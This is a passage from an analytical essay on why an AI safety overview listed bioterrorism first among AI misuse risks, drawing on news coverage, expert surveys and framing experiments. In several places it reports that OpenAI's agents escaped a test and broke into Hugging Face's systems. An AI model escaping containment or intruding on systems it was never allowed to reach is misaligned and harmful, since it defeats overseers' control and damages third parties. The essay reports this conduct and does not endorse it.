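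The interview also covered Hendrycks's textbook for about seven minutes. Large news organizations seem to have ignored the book when it came out and were more interested in Hendrycks himself. According to Schmidt Sciences, he was on Time's first list of influential people in AI in 2023, a Vox list in 2024 and a Forbes list in 2025. Such lists can make his views better known, but they don't show that journalists adopted the bioterrorism-first order.

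The May 2023 statement lasted longer in the press than the categories did. In a 2025 Scientific American article, a RAND scientist quoted it in full but dated it to 2024. The scientist wrote that pandemics and nuclear war seemed real and tangible, while the idea of AI wiping out humanity seemed less tangible. The statement had used pandemics as a comparison in much the same way.

By 2026, bioweapons were prominent in the news again, but journalists had sources other than CAIS. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that almost all the AI leaders it had asked in private most feared a killer pathogen. The month before, five of the industry's best-known executives had signed an open letter about AI and bioweapons. One of them, Alexandr Wang, had written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, so he knew CAIS's argument. But the company of another signatory, Dario Amodei, was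 studying the danger before CAIS published the overview.

Axios called the pathogen scenario plausible but not likely. It cited a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts gave AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That figure isn't the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, and Axios didn't give a separate one for biology. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

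Three days later, Axios published *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a list based on the same study. A reporter who wanted a list of dangers could now take one from a recent survey instead of using CAIS's three-year-old categories.

Journalists published more lists in September, during the wider debate about whether AI could end humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives two main paths to disaster, misuse and loss of control, and names biological weapons first under misuse. It leaves out accidents inside organizations and mentions competition only as an obstacle to prevention. The two paths resemble half of CAIS's scheme, but the UK government had also separated misuse from loss of control in 2023, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

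Some journalists relied on an AI company as their source. In a short Semafor piece, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind researcher had warned the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

Recent events also affected the order of risks. ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) began with loss of control, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The article quoted Peter Slattery of the AI Risk Repository, who took the danger seriously but was unsure how feasible it was for AI to keep improving itself. It also quoted Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University, who thought the media gave existential risk more attention than its likelihood justified.

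ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article, mentioned an unstoppable disease first in its opening sentence but discussed nuclear war before biology. On biology, it relied on a RAND report and on Anthropic, which said it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more harmful, though such research can also lead to better vaccines. This is an example of a real request to a real system, which CAIS lacked in 2023, but it doesn't show that the user meant harm or that the system's help would have worked.

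The Associated Press also quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who dismissed the AI companies' worst-case scenarios as science fiction that helps them recruit staff. He was objecting to doomsday arguments in general and, like the critics in the BBC's coverage three years earlier, didn't address how much AI would help someone who wanted to make a pathogen.

MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition came closer to that question. The summary of its *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The Day AI Creates Bioweapons"), from September 2026, includes the view of many scientists that existing safeguards are sufficient. But the 40,000 toxic molecules are also in the headline. Four years after the experiment, an editor was still using chemistry to introduce a story about biological weapons, as CAIS had done. The experiment was famous enough by then that the editor could have learned of it elsewhere.

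## Should bioterrorism come first, and does the order matter?

There is a good case for putting bioterrorism first in a list of ways people could use AI to kill millions. The case is weaker in a general introduction to AI misuse, because fraud, fake content and hacking are already common. The 2023 overview is somewhere between the two, because it is a paper about catastrophes that covers malicious use in general.

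### Four reasons to put a risk first

A writer might start with the risk that has the worst possible outcome, is most likely to cause a disaster, has the most evidence of present harm, or is easiest to explain. These criteria can produce different orders, as some invented figures show.

| Misuse of AI | Deaths if it happens | Chance of a mass-casualty event in a year | Confirmed cases so far | Readers who understand it from one sentence |
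|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 50 million | 0.1% | 0 | 90% |
| Attack on a power grid | 10,000 | 2% | 3 | 60% |
| Phone scam with a cloned voice | 0 | 0% | 40,000 | 95% |

In this example, the pandemic has the worst outcome, the grid attack is the most likely to kill many people, and the scam has the most evidence and is the easiest to explain.

Multiplying deaths by probability gives an expected 50,000 deaths a year from the pandemic and 200 from the grid attack. The pandemic would stay ahead unless its probability were below 1 in 250,000 a year. So someone who thinks the figure of 0.1 percent is a hundred times too high should still put biology first, if expected deaths are what matter. But nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million for something that has never happened. The calculation also leaves out every harm except death.

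Real people's answers also depend on whether they are asked about likelihood or impact. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered US voters to rate the two separately for 18 scenarios. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, as less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging.

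Relative to other risks, the voters considered misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the researchers were complacent or the voters were reacting to an emotive subject. The team had invited 8,000 researchers, so those who responded may not have been typical of their field.

### The case for biology

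A pathogen can keep spreading without further help from the attacker, so Grey and Segerie consider AI-enabled bioweapons a different class of threat. They add that the costs favor the attacker. A nerve agent harms only people who come into contact with it, so the attacker needs more of it to harm more people. Computer worms also copy themselves, but their victims can often disconnect the machines and restore them from backups.

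80,000 Hours ranks cyberattacks below bioweapons partly because even the most damaging ones wouldn't come close to causing extinction. To cause extinction, a cyberattack would have to lead to something else, such as the launch of nuclear weapons or the theft of information needed for a bioweapon. This is a good argument about extinction, but the overview's definition of catastrophe also includes disasters that most people would survive, and a long failure of power and water supplies might qualify.

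Another argument is that AI could let a few people do what used to take many. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* includes a version of it. Large projects have always needed many willing workers, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as genocide. If AI did most of the work, a handful of people might be enough. This applies to many weapons, but especially to pathogens, because they multiply after release. AI Impacts also gives the main objection, that the argument describes an effect but not its strength. The laboratory trials of AI assistance haven't settled how strong it is.

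There are also known safeguards against biological attacks. 80,000 Hours recommends screening DNA orders and building AI models that refuse to help with weapons. Better disease monitoring would help with natural epidemics too, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no terrorist ever attacked. These safeguards are a good reason to begin a policy paper with biology, because readers learn about a danger and what can be done about it, but they do little to justify the order in the first chapter of the CAIS textbook, which leaves out the biosecurity proposals.

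### The case against

There is no confirmed case of a mass-casualty biological attack that AI made possible. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes well-documented harm from scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. It also reports that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI in cyberattacks.

*Nature*'s editors made a similar argument about existential risk in 2023, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing harm today. Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. As his title suggests, he thinks a very large possible disaster needs less evidence to deserve attention. Price is a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of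 Existential Risk, so he had long been on one side of this debate.

His reply is convincing against anyone who wants to ignore bioterrorism. It doesn't show that bioterrorism should come first, because someone who cares about both kinds of risk still has to begin with one of them.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worse for bioterrorism than for fraud, because a government can use the first thousand scams to improve its response, but the first clear evidence of AI-assisted bioterrorism could be an epidemic.

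In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that a focus on hypothetical CBRN weapons has obscured how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. These uses put civilians' lives at risk, but they don't fit neatly under malicious use because the people responsible may believe they are acting lawfully.

One reply to the complaint about distraction is that critics need to explain how the distraction happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the complaint into steps. For instance, critics may say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and the investment could have caused the fear of existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't necessarily stop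 people from dealing with present harms. This weakens the claim that warnings cause neglect, but it doesn't answer the narrower point that a policy paper has limited space and its readers have limited time.

### The dispute over open models

The scenario of a terrorist downloading a powerful AI model and removing its safeguards is a vivid argument for restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. The overview favored such restrictions, while the blogger 1a3orn thought the biological evidence for them was too weak. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker complain that the focus on CBRN weapons has narrowed the policy debate to measures such as limits on computing power and on the release of models. They are open to some restrictions, and suggest that it may be necessary to keep personal data and military AI separate from commercial models.

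Bengio and colleagues give the other side's reasons without recommending a policy. Developers can't recall an open model after releasing it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody can monitor everything people do with it. They also say open models have significant benefits for research and business, particularly for people with fewer resources.

Most of these concerns would apply even if biological weapons didn't exist, because criminals can also use open models for fraud and hacking. Biology makes the potential harm greater, since a single mistaken release could in theory contribute to millions of deaths. But restricting an open model has drawbacks from the first day, and the benefit depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Someone could reasonably put bioterrorism first and still prefer DNA screening to limits on open models.

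### Why 2026 helped the case for cyberattacks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This wasn't malicious use in CAIS's sense, because no person had set out to cause harm. But it was an actual attack, while the evidence about biological weapons still came from tests and supervised trials. A writer who wants to open with a severe event that has already happened now has a better example in hacking than in biology. The overview discusses cyberattacks under the AI race, so this choice didn't arise there.

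The best order depends on the writer's purpose. Biology should come first in an account of how AI could help a few people kill millions, as long as the writer gives that as the reason for the order. An introduction to malicious use in general should probably start with hacking, which is already happening and could also become catastrophic.

### How do other people order misuse?

The survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites gives one possible order. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the five scenarios that caused the most concern:

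| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

If CAIS had used this order, its material on persuasion would have come first, with bioterrorism and concentrated power tied for second. But the percentages measure how many people were concerned, not how strongly, so someone who felt substantial concern about fake videos counted the same as someone who felt extreme concern about viruses. Grace and colleagues also point out that they can't tell whether respondents considered a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous.

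*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Axios's 2026 lists of AI dangers, separated these questions better. It surveyed the experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. On a five-point scale of severity, they gave almost the same average rating to a category that combines weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm (3.49) and to false information (3.44). But they estimated that, without extra precautions, the first category had a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 12.8 percent for false information.

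The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power, chosen by 23.5 percent. The first category also covers hacking, so these results don't rank bioterrorism by itself. Saeri and colleagues had a separate category for dangerous AI capabilities, and they acknowledge that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon could belong in both.

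The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts biological and chemical risks last among malicious uses, after AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the order. It runs roughly from familiar harms to uncertain ones, though they put manipulation before cyberattacks even though they describe it as not yet widespread. Although it comes last, the section on biology and chemistry is about as long as the ones on manipulation and cyberattacks.

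Even this order isn't consistent, because Bengio and colleagues mention biological weapons just before cyberattacks in their list of developments since the previous edition. Hendrycks was one of the informal reviewers, so ignorance of CAIS's view can't explain the report's section order.

Lists of more immediate problems often don't put biology first either. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee's examples of near-term security risks began with cyberattacks. The committee considered catastrophic risks less likely but couldn't rule them out. In a US survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), the most concerning of eight possible outcomes was that fake photos and audio could be used to manipulate an election. AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving up personal information came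 second.

### Does framing change people's minds?

Reading about existential risk from AI makes people somewhat more worried about it, but doesn't consistently make them less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom.

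Participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different subjects but similar writing. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk news. An asterisk means the effect wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi don't report a result.

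| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for a distraction effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. People in that study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

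These results make it less likely that opening with bioterrorism would stop readers from caring about fraud. But the experiments were about existential risk in general, and someone can fear a terrorist with a virus without believing that AI threatens humanity's survival.

They also measured individuals' opinions, not institutions' decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the results do not show how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister could remain worried about scams and still give the whole budget to biosecurity. This gap in the evidence matters because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety as partly a struggle over these scarce resources.

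### Messages about weapons

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to testing bioterrorism. They wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, one of which was weapons of mass destruction.

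Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had what Trippenbach and colleagues call "modest engagement", while people were more likely to choose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So weapons seem to motivate people more than extinction does, but less than possible job loss. The test can't show whether bioweapons work better than scams or hacking, because it tested neither of those themes.

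A smaller poll gives some evidence that arguments about weapons persuade people. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Katja Grace describes how AI Impacts asked people for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then read one of 11 arguments and answered again. The argument that AI will help people develop other catastrophic technologies, such as engineered plagues, was among those that raised the estimates most.

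In the main round, 65 percent of people didn't change their estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average increase was only about 1.3 percent. With 500 people and 11 arguments, about 45 people read each one, too few for a reliable ranking. One "argument" was a control, only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, so it's hard to know what their ratings meant.

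The argument from expert opinion did worst in that poll. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a similar problem in its July 2026 focus groups, where warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face and found that catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible.

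Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and gives no figure for the improvement. If the improvement did come from using a real incident, bioterrorism is at a disadvantage as an opening example, because the Tokyo subway attack, though real, involved neither AI nor a pathogen.

### Has anyone tested the order?

No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of moving bioterrorism to a different place in an account of AI misuse. The closest thing to an alternative to CAIS's order is the Engagious script, which starts with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then describes Hugging Face, and only then mentions people who use AI to cause a catastrophe. But the firm used this order because it already believed that present concerns would make later warnings more credible, and it didn't try the reverse.

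In their third study, Hoes and Gilardi randomized the order in which people rated the statements. Researchers do this so that the order won't bias the averages, but it doesn't show what effect the order had.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether the order matters by giving people the overview's section on malicious use with its subsections in different orders, then asking which misuse worried them most and which policies they supported. If they compared two versions, they would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference (a tenth of a standard deviation). They should also let people stop reading early, because the order may matter mostly because some people never reach the later subsections.

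The order may have affected what other documents took from CAIS. Fox News and the textbook's review questions both kept bioterrorism, which comes first, and left out concentrated power, which comes last. But BlueDot kept concentrated power and left out the release of AI agents, which comes second, so position can't be the whole explanation. Bioterrorism may have been kept because it makes a better story.
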